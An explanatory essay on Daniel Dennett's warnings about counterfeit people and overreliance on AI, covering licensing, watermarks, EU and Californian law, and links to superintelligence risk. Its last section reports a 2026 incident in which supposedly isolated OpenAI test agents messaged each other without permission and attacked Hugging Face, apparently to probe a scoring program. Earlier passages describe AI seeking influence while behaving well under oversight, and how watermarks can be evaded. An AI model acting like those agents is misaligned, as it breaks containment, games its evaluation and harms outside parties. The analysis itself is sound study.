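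Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, gave much the same warning in his August 2025 essay *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He was concerned about "seemingly conscious AI", which would show all the outward signs of consciousness but which he believed would not be conscious. He thought companies could build it within two or three years, and feared that people would then campaign for AI systems to have rights and even citizenship. He urged companies to avoid designs that suggest feelings or a self. This was a notable concession from an executive who sells AI assistants, although his competitors can still profit from making theirs more endearing.

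Suleyman's concern is closer to Dennett's fake companion for the elderly than to the fake neighbour. The user knows the companion is a machine but may still come to believe that it loves her. A law requiring AI systems to identify themselves would expose the neighbour, but Lemoine already knew he was talking to an AI system.

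## Licences, labels and liability

Dennett offered no remedy in the 2015 essay, but he proposed several later. In 2019 he wanted users of powerful AI systems to be more skilled and the companies selling those systems to be more candid. In 2023 he called for watermarks, strict liability and long prison sentences. The 2019 proposals mostly address overreliance and the 2023 proposals mostly address impersonation, so a law that deals with one problem can do almost nothing about the other.

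### Licensing the operators

In his 2019 essay, Dennett compared people who use powerful AI systems at work to pharmacists and crane operators, whose mistakes can kill. He wanted governments to license these users in the same way and make them carry a bond, which is an insurer's guarantee to pay the victims if the user does harm. Because insurers would then have their own money at stake, he expected them to press AI companies to search for weaknesses, reveal them, and train users to watch for them.

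To get a licence, an operator would have to pass "a sort of inverted Turing test", which tests the human judge instead of the machine. She would pass only if she could find the system's gaps and the places where it oversteps its limits. The test is meant for people like the sailor who didn't know that his tide software ignored the weather.

The hospital example suggests a pass mark, because the doctor there improved on the machine only if more than a third of the cases she overruled were unusual. In an exam with 100 cases, 10 of them unusual, a candidate who overrules the system in 6 unusual cases and 9 ordinary ones should pass, because 40% of her interventions (6 of 15) were in unusual cases. If she overruled it in only 4 unusual cases and the same number of ordinary ones, her share would be 31% (4 of 13) and she should fail. Dennett mentions only spotting weaknesses, but an exam that rewarded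 only that would pass anyone who distrusted every answer.

Dennett expected the training to be unpleasant. He called the ability to resist treating an apparent person as a person "an ugly talent, reeking of racism or species-ism", and thought even the best operators would sometimes befriend their tools. This may be less of a problem than he feared, because in the study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming, people who thought a language model was conscious were no more likely to take its advice. An operator might therefore be fond of a system and still judge its answers well.

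Keeping licences up to date would be harder. A crane will work the same way next year, but AI companies revise their models every few months, and an operator's knowledge of the gaps could become outdated with each version. Licensing is also impractical for general chatbots, which hundreds of millions of people use, though it suits a hospital's diagnostic system much better.

Some chatbot users, such as lawyers, already need a professional licence, which they can lose. In 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had invented. The story received wide coverage, yet the legal researcher Damien Charlotin had listed several hundred similar cases by the end of 2025. Penalties clearly didn't make every lawyer check their citations, but the total doesn't show that penalties had no effect, because lawyers were also using AI much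 more by then.

### Listing the gaps

Dennett also wanted companies to publish the kinds of question each system "cannot responsibly" answer. He expected these lists to be far longer than the lists of side effects recited in American drug advertisements, and he wanted heavy penalties for manufacturers who "overlook" flaws.

Listing a system's known gaps is feasible when the system has one job. The maker of a program that reads chest scans can say that it never tested the program on young children. Such a list is much less feasible for a chatbot that will attempt any question. The programmer of CYRUS could have listed its trouble with female heads of state only if she had thought to ask about them, and then she might have fixed the program instead. A list can cover only the gaps somebody has found, and readers may assume that anything missing from it is safe.

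A further proposal was to hold people morally and legally accountable for encouraging others to trust a system more than it deserves. Ordinary consumer law can already do some of this. The American company DoNotPay advertised its service as "the world's first robot lawyer". In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that the company had never tested whether the service performed as well as a human lawyer, and DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and notify past subscribers.

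The DoNotPay case was fairly easy because the company had made a claim that regulators could check. Dennett's charge that humanlike touches are false advertising would be harder to prove. A sympathetic voice can make a chatbot seem wiser than it is, but a court would have to decide what the chatbot's maker had claimed by using that voice.

### The pattern on banknotes

In his 2023 *Atlantic* essay, Dennett endorsed the historian Yuval Noah Harari's demand that AI be required to disclose that it is AI, and suggested borrowing a method used against counterfeit money.

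Many banknotes carry a pattern of five small circles, repeated across the note at different angles. On American $20 bills, the circles are the zeros in tiny yellow 20s. Some colour copiers won't copy any page on which they detect the pattern. The security researcher Markus Kuhn discovered it in 2002 while experimenting with a copier that wouldn't reproduce banknotes, and named it the EURion constellation, after the euro and Orion.

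Image-editing programs such as Photoshop use a separate system that detects a hidden digital watermark instead of the circles. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which developed it, reports that several leading hardware and software manufacturers adopted it voluntarily. The system blocks the image without tracking the user.

Dennett wanted AI companies to put a watermark like the one on banknotes in everything their systems produce. Phones, computers and televisions would detect it and interrupt the message with a warning. He admitted that the banknote system was not foolproof, but thought defeating it took more effort than it was worth for almost anyone.

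Central banks put a pattern on genuine notes, and copiers that detect it won't reproduce them, so the system doesn't need the forger's cooperation. Dennett's watermark would go on the fakes instead, so it would work only if the counterfeiter, or the company whose model he uses, chose to add it. A swindler who runs a downloaded model on his own computer can leave it out.

A closer equivalent would be a mark for real people, such as a credential showing that a human had written a message. Schliesser points out that passwords, two-factor verification and identity cards have already accustomed people to proving who they are. But he also fears that governments may go too far in this direction.

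Money has other protections too. The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the system as one layer among several, alongside security features that the public can examine, and notes that nobody reimburses a person who accepts a fake note. A shopkeeper therefore has good reason to check a suspicious £50, whereas someone who shares a fake person's post usually loses nothing. So the low level of counterfeiting that Dennett admired is weak evidence for what a watermark could do alone.

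### Why text is harder to mark

A program can watermark a digital photograph by slightly changing many of its millions of pixels, without anyone noticing. Changing a single letter in a text usually produces a spelling mistake, so a watermark in plain text has to be in the choice of words.

John Kirchenbauer and colleagues at the University of Maryland described a way to watermark a language model's text in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). Before the model picks each word, a secret rule uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list, and the model then favours green words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who knows the rule can count the green words and check whether there are more of them than chance would produce.

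If the lists are the same size, about half the words in human writing will be green. Suppose 70% of the words in a marked text are green. A 200-word passage would then have 140 green words instead of about 100, and a human writer would reach 140 by chance less than once in a hundred million passages. A 20-word message would have 14 instead of about 10, and a human writer would reach 14 by chance about once in 17 messages. Short text messages, the kind a counterfeit friend would send, are therefore almost impossible to mark reliably.

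Editing weakens the signal. If someone's changes to the longer passage reduced the green words to 120, a human writer would reach that count by chance about once in 350 passages. A website that used this threshold to check a million human-written passages would wrongly flag nearly 3,000 of them. Factual answers are also hard to mark, because the word after "The capital of France is" has to be "Paris", whichever list it is on.

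According to Google's documentation for SynthID Text, a related system, the watermark survives mild paraphrasing, but thorough rewriting or translation greatly reduces the detector's confidence. Image watermarks generally hold up better under cropping and compression, but deliberate attempts to remove them sometimes succeed. In *UnMarker* (2025), Andre Kassis and Urs Hengartner of the University of Waterloo reported that their removal tool cut the highest detection rate among the most resistant marks they tested to 43%.

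Even a mark that survives is useless if nobody displays it. In October 2025 the *Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video, with a standard digital label attached, to eight social platforms. Only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, in a notice in the description. Dennett's plan required device manufacturers to cooperate, and this small test suggests that it would have required the platforms to cooperate too.

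### What would the crime be?

Dennett's proposed ban covered both making counterfeit people and passing them along. He opposed capital punishment but wrote that it would be "reassuring" to know that executives and their technicians risked life in prison and billions in restitution. He also called for strict liability, under which a victim does not have to prove negligence or bad intent.

The essay does not distinguish between these proposals. Read literally, it would allow a court to imprison an engineer for life without showing that she had been careless. Dennett may have meant strict liability to apply only to compensation, but he does not say so. Splice Today's *I Am the Most Dangerous Artifact in Human History* criticises him for not making clear what he wanted to punish, and asks whether he meant ChatGPT.

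This objection is fair, because almost any capable language model can pass as a person if someone tells it to. Counterfeiting law offers some help, since passing a fake note is generally a crime only if the person knows it is fake. Without a similar rule, a man who introduced his online friend to his sister would commit a crime if the friend turned out to be a program. A workable offence might be knowingly using AI to make someone believe they are dealing with a human, when they have not agreed to the pretence. That would cover the fake neighbour in a political campaign but not a researcher running a Turing test.

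Schliesser notes that strict liability is already common in product liability around the world. The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, which member states must apply from 9 December 2026, extends strict liability to software, including AI. A patient injured by a diagnostic system will have to show that the system was defective and caused the injury, but not that its maker was careless.

The directive covers harms such as injury, damaged property and lost data. A voter who changes her mind after talking to an AI posing as a neighbour has suffered none of these, and neither has the real neighbour whom people stop believing. Strict liability therefore fits the danger Dennett described in 2015, bad decisions by machines, better than the loss of trust he proposed it for in 2023. He also wanted AI companies to be liable for any misuse of their products. This goes well beyond liability for defects,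 which would not normally make a crane manufacturer pay when a thief uses its crane to steal a cash machine.

Dennett did not expect any law to work completely. "It won't be perfect, but it will help," he told the journalist Tom Chatfield in an interview that jmason (2026) quotes.

### The law in October 2026

Legislators have adopted milder versions of several of these ideas. The table lists each remedy, the error it is meant to prevent, and a comparable legal rule.

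| Dennett's remedy | Error it targets | Comparable rule |
|---|---|---|
| Licensed and bonded operators, inverted Turing test | Misjudging where a system is reliable, or failing to check it | The EU will require competent, trained people to oversee high-risk AI |
| Lists of questions a system can't answer | Misjudging where a system is reliable | The EU will require instructions that state a high-risk system's limitations |
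| Liability for encouraging trust | Crediting a system with too much ability | Consumer law forbids deceptive claims |
| Watermarks and disclosure | Taking a machine for a person | EU and Californian law require some disclosure |
| Strict liability | Selling a harmful system | EU product liability law will cover software |
| Prison | Making or passing counterfeit people | National criminal law already punishes fraud |

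None of the remedies directly addresses deskilling. A demanding licence exam might do so indirectly, if operators had to retake it and could pass only by keeping the skills they use to check the machine.

Article 50 of the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act deals with impersonation. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), chatbots have had to identify themselves as AI since 2 August 2026. This duty does not apply where it is already obvious that the user is dealing with AI. Deepfakes, and AI-generated text published on matters of public interest, must carry clear labels. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

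Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act comes closest to Dennett's watermark. It requires AI companies to put machine-readable marks on synthetic audio, images, video and text, as Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains. Systems that reached the market on or after 2 August must comply immediately. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July, gave older systems until 2 December. The Act doesn't require phones or televisions to display the mark, so it omits the half of Dennett's plan that would have warned users.

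The Commission has also published a voluntary code of practice on how to comply. The European Commission (2026) says companies that sign the code will be able to use it to demonstrate compliance once the Commission and the EU's AI Board approve it.

Publishers can leave the label off AI-generated text if a person has reviewed it and someone holds editorial responsibility. IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* reports that, under the code, media companies may rely on their existing editorial procedures for this. The exception fits Dennett's view of persons quite well, since it requires someone to answer for the text, and he objected to counterfeit people partly because they cannot answer for what they say.

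Article 14 requires makers of high-risk systems to design them so that human overseers can understand their limits and override or stop them. The article also names automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output, and requires that overseers be able to remain aware of it. The physicians' trial gives reason to doubt that awareness is enough, since 20 hours of training on AI did not fully protect doctors from ChatGPT's errors. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical traits, the article generally also requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This is a stronger safeguard, although the same mistaken match may sway both people.

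These oversight rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the official text of the Omnibus, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The EU said it did this mainly because technical standards and national enforcement bodies were delayed.

Older systems may be exempt from the rules for much longer. If a company sells the first unit of a diagnostic system before August 2028, it can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it does not significantly change the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. But an unchanged system can become less safe if its patients change, as in the hospital example.

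The Omnibus also moved away from Dennett's idea of requiring training. The original Act required organisations to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff develop that knowledge, because the EU decided the stricter duty was too burdensome, especially for small companies.

California began regulating what Dennett calls "counterfeit people" before he used the term. Since 2019 it has banned using undisclosed bots to deceive people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. A 2025 law goes further by requiring operators of companion chatbots to disclose that a chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. If operators know that a user is a child, they must repeat the disclosure at least every three hours and suggest a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000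 per violation.

California has also adopted a rule closer to the way central banks mark genuine banknotes. From 2028, under a 2025 amendment to its AI Transparency Act, makers of new cameras and phones will have to let users put a hidden mark in genuine photographs and recordings. The Act's rules on marking AI output cover images, video and audio, but not text.

China's rules on humanlike AI services, in force since July 2026, address emotional attachment as well as deception. The draft that the country's Internet regulator published in December 2025 would have required providers to remind users to take a break after two hours of continuous use and to respond to signs of emotional dependence. It also proposed to stop providers from simulating elderly users' relatives. A notice saying "this is AI" would not have eased Dennett's worry about fake companions for old people.

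### When the label is true and people trust it anyway

A label can convince people that an AI wrote a message without making the message less persuasive. In 2025 Isabel Gallegos and colleagues at Stanford tested this with 1,601 Americans, who read AI-generated messages about public policy. The researchers told some participants that an AI had written the message, others that a human expert had, and the rest nothing. Nearly 95% of those who saw a label believed it. The messages shifted opinions by almost 10 percentage points on average, and the labels did not significantly change that effect.

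That experiment measured how persuasive a single message was, not how much people rely on a system for decisions. But the participants in Shaw and Nave's experiments knew they were consulting an AI assistant, and its wrong answers still misled many of them. A label might even increase reliance among people who prefer advice from an algorithm, as the laypeople in Logg, Minson and Moore's study did.

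Labels seem to help more when they tell people which answers to doubt, as the traffic lights beside ChatGPT's recommendations did for doctors. Such a light puts Dennett's list of unanswerable questions into practice by warning doctors when they need it, rather than in a manual. The AI Act already requires chatbots to be identified as AI, but its requirement to explain where a new diagnostic system is likely to fail does not apply until August 2028.

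## Rival or complement to the superintelligence worry?

A government that accepted Dennett's whole warning would still have to decide what to do about superintelligence. It could just license operators and label chatbots if superintelligence is not also a danger. If both dangers are real, the government would need further policies, and it would help to know whether any single policy reduces both.

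### Four possible relations

The two dangers could be related in four ways.

1. Exclusion. They cannot both be real, so anyone who accepts one should stop worrying about the other.
2. Competition. Both may be real, but attention and money that go to one are lost to the other.
3. Addition. Both are real and have separate causes, so the total risk is greater than either risk alone.
4. Causation. One makes the other more likely.

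The claim that the two worries exclude each other is the hardest to defend. A machine can't be both clueless and superintelligent about the same task, but a society uses many machines, and they change. People could be harmed by trusting clueless systems in one decade and face a superintelligence in the next.

The consequences for policy depend on whether the two risks add together or one causes the other. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that people will cede far too much authority to machines and a 5% chance that a superintelligence will take control. If the two are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.8 × 0.95) = 24%. A government that halves the first risk lowers the total to 14.5% but leaves the risk from superintelligence at 5%.

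Now suppose that a superintelligence has a 13% chance of taking control in a society that has already ceded too much authority, and a 3% chance otherwise. Its overall chance is still 5%:

(0.2 × 13%) + (0.8 × 3%) = 5%

If the government halves the chance of ceding too much authority, this risk falls as well:

(0.1 × 13%) + (0.9 × 3%) = 4%

If ceding judgment to machines makes dangerous superintelligence more likely, Dennett's remedies would also give some protection against it. The two worries could compete for people's effort whether or not one risk increases the other.

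### Dennett's position from 2015 to 2023

The ending of the 2015 essay seems to dismiss the superintelligence worry, because Dennett writes that the real danger "is not" intelligent machines usurping people's role. Earlier in the essay, he only compares the two dangers. He calls the problem of ceding judgment to mindless machines "more pressing" and says it has a "much closer tipping point", which implies that superintelligence is a more distant danger. That comparison fits his admission that the singularity is possible in principle, whereas the ending conflicts with it, so the ending is probably a rhetorical flourish.

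His 2017 book is more careful. In a passage that Philosophy Break quotes, he says he is not worried about super-intelligent agents enslaving humanity, but sees other scenarios that are "less dramatic, but much more likely". He counts both as risks, but puts the probability of the first close to zero. New evidence could change that judgment.

In Brockman's transcript of the 2019 debate, Dennett says he "wouldn't put the emphases" where Chalmers does, but he comes closer to the superintelligence worry than he did in 2015. He describes two ways to turn pattern-finding systems into agents. Engineers could choose the goals and install them from the top down, which he considers brittle and much harder than people expect. Or they could let the systems learn and evolve from the bottom up, in which case "we will not be in control". If Chalmers is right that market pressures will inevitably produce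 autonomous AI, Dennett says, "we're in for a very bad future indeed".

This is the usual worry about superintelligence in conditional form, though Dennett thought the condition was far from being met. Companies have since built agents mostly by training them, which is closer to his bottom-up method than to installing goals by hand. Anyone who accepted his conditional at the time therefore has more reason to be afraid now.

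By 2023 Dennett feared a loss of control that did not require superintelligence. Schliesser calls Dennett's warning about counterfeit people a partial "road to serfdom" argument, after the economist Friedrich Hayek's book. In such an argument, decision-makers unintentionally bring about a loss of freedom that the right observer could foresee. The description also fits the staircase in Dennett's 2015 essay.

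Schliesser thought the two worries competed. He wrote in June 2023 that Dennett's essay had not reshaped public discussion because the idea of extinction by AI was scarier and much better funded. This was one reader's impression a few weeks after the essay appeared, and Hoes and Gilardi's experiments found little sign of such competition in individuals. Dennett's own conduct also complicates Schliesser's view, since he had signed a warning about extinction eleven days before Schliesser wrote.

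### The extinction statement

The one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* calls for making it a global priority to reduce "the risk of extinction from AI", alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, released it on 30 May 2023, two weeks after the date that Tufts University's *Publications* gives for the *Atlantic* essay. The listed signatories include Dennett and Chalmers. According to the Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), the organisation verified signatories by email or personal contact, so Dennett almost certainly agreed to sign.

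His signature is strong evidence against exclusion, because someone who thought only clueless machines were dangerous would not ask the world to make preventing extinction a priority. The signature also fits badly with the distraction premise. The Center for AI Safety says it wanted to "open up discussion" of the most severe risks, but in 2015 Dennett had complained that people were discussing them too much.

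The statement doesn't specify how AI could cause extinction, so people could agree to it for very different reasons, and we can't tell from Dennett's signature why he signed. The security expert Bruce Schneier, who also signed, wrote on his blog within days that he did not think AI posed a risk of extinction. He had signed with the comparison to pandemics and nuclear war in mind. Dennett may have read the statement the same way, or he may have thought that a society without trust could no longer prevent a war or contain a disease. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, David Krueger and David Duvenaud also signed, and all three later helped develop accounts in which people lose control gradually, without a sudden takeover.

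Dennett's last interview suggests that he had probably not come to expect a takeover. When Carter asked him about the existential threat from machines that can think as well as people, Dennett said that some thinkers imagined AI "becoming conscious, becoming alive and taking over the world and enslaving us", and added, "Yawn!" He then said that losing the capacity for trust "could be the end of civilisation".

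Dennett's signature and his yawn are consistent if he believed that AI could destroy a civilisation without conquering it. But he dismissed less with the yawn than he seemed to. A superintelligence could be dangerous without being conscious or alive, as Russell had implied with his question in 2019, and it would have little use for human slaves.

### Why the two dangers might be rivals

The best argument that the two worries are rivals is that making machines more competent could reduce one danger and increase the other. In 2015 Dennett warned against giving machines more authority than their competence justifies. If a hospital lets a system decide a fixed set of cases, each improvement in the system narrows the gap between its authority and its competence, and a perfect system would close it. The danger from superintelligence grows with competence, because a system with a badly chosen goal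 does more damage the better it is at reaching that goal.

The remedies can conflict too, so a hospital or an army could receive opposite advice about the same machine. A reader of the 2015 essay might test the machine's accuracy and give it authority once its results were good enough. Someone worried about superintelligence would consider this dangerous, because a system that sought authority for its own ends would have every reason to do well on the test. Its accuracy would not show what it would do once people depended on it.

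The argument assumes that authority stays fixed while competence grows. Suppose a system can handle 60 of a firm's 100 kinds of decision, and the firm lets it make 65. The next version can handle 80, and the firm is so impressed that it lets the system make 95. Although the system is more competent, it now makes 15 kinds of decision it can't handle, up from 5. Dennett's reasonable-steps premise gives some reason to expect this, because each success gives people a reason to hand over more.

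Progress therefore reduces Dennett's danger only where machines improve faster than people hand over authority. Where authority grows faster, progress makes both dangers worse.

### Incentives to remove the human

In the 2019 debate, Chalmers gave a reason to expect AI's authority to grow quickly. Biological systems would become "slow and creaky" beside AI, he said, so anyone competing in finance, war or science would have a strong incentive to let AI act directly. His examples were cars and weapons that move from advising people to acting for them.

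He doubted that good intentions would prevent this. He had attended a conference at Asilomar that produced 23 ethical principles for AI, including one against an arms race. He asked whether the Americans and the Chinese, in a military confrontation, would really hold back because of a "regulation from a seminar". When he spoke at West Point, the US military academy, he asked whether the military should try to prevent superintelligence. He was told no, because an American superintelligence would be better than a Chinese one.

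If Chalmers is right, ceding judgment to mindless machines would make a later superintelligence more dangerous. A superintelligence that could only give advice would have to persuade people to act on it. If AI were already placing trades and firing weapons, a superintelligence that replaced the older systems would have that power from the start. People would have handed over much of the control needed for a takeover, for reasons that made sense in each case, before any system was capable of one.

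Chalmers did not think this required malice. He told the audience that ordinary incentives to make money, win wars or solve problems could have effects "just as concerning as Terminator-style scenarios", and probably much more likely. Dennett could have said the same, and at the end of the evening he remarked that they agreed more than he had expected.

The main objection is that incentives also favour keeping people involved. Airliners have had capable autopilots for decades but still carry two pilots, because regulators require it and passengers would probably object to an empty cockpit. The pressure to remove people is greatest where the fastest competitor wins and others suffer from its mistakes.

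Stock trading comes close to meeting both conditions, and computers did take over much of it. On 6 May 2010 American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. Regulators responded by requiring automatic pauses in the trading of any major share whose price moves too far too quickly. The pauses gave people time to look before trading resumed, without putting a person back into every trade. Chalmers's argument is stronger for war, where no regulator has authority over both sides.

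### Machines that reach the wrong target

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, described two further ways of losing control in *What Failure Looks Like* (2019). The first arises because people can train a machine only on what they can measure. For example, police can measure reported crimes more easily than actual ones, and a system trained to reduce reports might discourage victims from coming forward. As such systems become more powerful, they widen the gap between the measured figures and what people want, while the figures appear to show success.

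This resembles the 2015 warning in that nobody intends harm and each system performs well by the standard its users chose. But Christiano's police system is extremely good at reaching the wrong target, so making it more competent would make matters worse.

His second scenario is closer to a takeover. Gaining influence helps with many different tasks, so training might produce systems that seek influence for its own sake. They would behave well while people could still correct them. Then a war, cyberattack or natural disaster might cause many automated systems to fail or misbehave at once. The kind of dependence Dennett feared would prevent people from recovering, though it would not be what made the systems seek influence.

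The economist Robin Hanson objected in 2019 that economic research on agents who act for others does not suggest that smarter agents betray their employers more badly. A client usually gains by hiring a better lawyer. This is a good reason not to assume that intelligence alone makes delegation worse. But the lawyer has a reputation to protect and can go to prison, and the client can consult another lawyer. If Dennett is right about promises, a machine might have much less to lose.

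### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose control without a takeover, a conspiracy among machines or a sudden jump in machines' abilities. They think economies and governments serve people partly because these institutions need them. People can vote, strike and boycott, but even if they couldn't, institutions would have to give them some consideration because people work, pay taxes and staff the army.

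The team's example is a cup of coffee. Farmers, shippers and baristas cooperate to provide it because customers can pay, and most customers can pay because they earn wages. In the United States, consumer spending is about 70% of GDP, and labour's share of GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century. If AI did most of the work, money would stop flowing mainly to workers, and businesses would have less reason to produce what workers want.

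States would change for a similar reason. A government that depends on its citizens' taxes has an interest in educating them and keeping them productive. Governments funded by oil revenue can be less responsive to their citizens, and Kulveit and colleagues expect the same of governments funded by taxes on AI profits. Soldiers and police officers can also refuse orders, which gives even dictators a reason for restraint. Automated forces might remove that check.

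The state could respond to people's loss of economic power by taxing AI companies and sharing the money. Citizens would then depend on the state for their income, while the state would no longer depend on their work. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economic remedy leaves people more exposed to a loss of political power.

The steps in this process would look much like Dennett's. A company that insisted on close human oversight would lose business to one that did not. Firms and individuals would also stop investing in skills they expected AI to replace, so deskilling would begin even before the machines were ready. However, the machines need not be clueless in Kulveit and colleagues' account. Each system may do exactly what its user asked while people as a whole lose influence. An operator who passed Dennett's inverted Turing test could not prevent this,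 because there might be no errors for her to find.

Kulveit and colleagues also use Dennett's example of the calculator, but they contrast it with AI. A calculator did the arithmetic and left people to decide when arithmetic was useful, whereas they expect AI to take over that decision too. Their scenario therefore requires machines that outperform people in almost every role, although those machines could arrive gradually. The disaster Dennett described in 2015 required no further breakthroughs, so it could happen much earlier.

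### Small harms and a final shock

Kasirzadeh's account relies on damage to society rather than human irrelevance. As Jedlička (2026) summarises it in *Why do we need social singularity?*, she distinguishes decisive risks, which are abrupt catastrophes such as a takeover, from accumulative risks, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it collapses. The harms she lists include manipulation, insecurity, surveillance, lost trust, economic disruption and violations of rights.

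*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of loss of control as unintentional, non-linear and involving many agents. Harms weaken society's resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe. A company that tests one model at a time could easily miss this danger. The paper places much of the work of managing it downstream, in how society uses AI and meets people's needs.

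Dennett's two warnings fit this pattern quite well. The loss of trust he feared in 2023 could be one of the harms that accumulate, and the Internet crash he feared in 2015 could be the final shock. A crash people might otherwise have survived calmly could do much more damage if they no longer believed official messages. He never combined the warnings this way, but doing so makes each more plausible.

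Jedlička objects that Kasirzadeh, like Kulveit and colleagues, includes only feedback that makes things worse. In both accounts, he argues, society slides towards disaster without meaningful opposition. He expects people to notice what is happening, interpret it in conflicting ways, organise and fight back. He cites the historian Alex Roland's image of technology opening a door, while people decide whether to go through it.

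This is a fair criticism of any claim that the slide is inevitable, but it is a little unfair to Kulveit and colleagues. They consider whether people would notice and resist, and argue that resistance would become less effective as people lost economic power. Strikes, for example, work because employers need the strikers. The outcome may therefore depend on when people object, since they have far more leverage while their work still matters.

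Jedlička also suggests that the expectation of superintelligence could disrupt society before any superintelligence exists, much as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. An army that expects its rival to build a superintelligence might hurry to give authority to the systems it already has, including ones that are not ready. Fear of the more distant danger would then help cause the nearer one, which would reverse the causation in Chalmers's argument. The attitude Chalmers met at West Point shows how this could happen, although the same fear might also lead governments to slow down.

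### The Hugging Face attack

The two dangers can be hard to separate in practice, as an incident in July 2026 shows. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of its AI agents when some of them broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (OpenAI, August 2026), OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible.

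METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers.

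One can describe these agents as clueless tools with too much authority or as goal-directed systems that escaped control. The table compares what each description explains.

| What happened | Clueless tools with too much authority | Goal-directed systems escaping control |
|---|---|---|
| Agents in a test attacked a real company | OpenAI trusted its isolation measures too much | The agents found a way to pursue their goal outside the test |
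| They shared messages and files without permission | Explains little | Cooperation helped them pursue the goal |
| They wanted to understand the scoring program | They did not grasp what the test was for | They were pursuing a better score |
| OpenAI took a week after the attack to identify its own agents | People had left too much of the supervision to automated safeguards | Explains little unless the agents hid what they were doing |

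"Clueless" poorly describes agents that could coordinate a successful attack on a technology company. OpenAI also had not ceded authority to them in the ordinary sense, since nobody had asked them to decide whether to attack Hugging Face. The company's overreliance was on the safeguards meant to contain the agents, which were not good enough, rather than on the agents' answers.

The word "escape" can also mislead. If METR is right about the motive, the agents were not trying to rule anyone or even to remain free. Their interest in the scoring program fits Christiano's first scenario better than a bid for power, because they were pursuing the score instead of what it was meant to measure. They still carried out a real attack, even though their goal was narrow.

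The two descriptions differ most over whether the agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. If they did not, they lacked comprehension in Dennett's sense, and a better grasp of the task might have stopped them. If they recognised it and attacked anyway, more comprehension would not have helped, and OpenAI would have needed to change the agents' goals or make the attack impossible.

Much less capable agents would probably have failed to break into Hugging Face, but even these agents could not have reached it if the barriers around them had been effective. In this small case, misplaced human trust gave competent systems an opportunity they would not otherwise have had.

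OpenAI's response is some evidence for Jedlička's view that people will push back. Axios (August 2026) reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused part of the training of its latest models. The pause lasted two weeks and began only after another company had discovered the attack.
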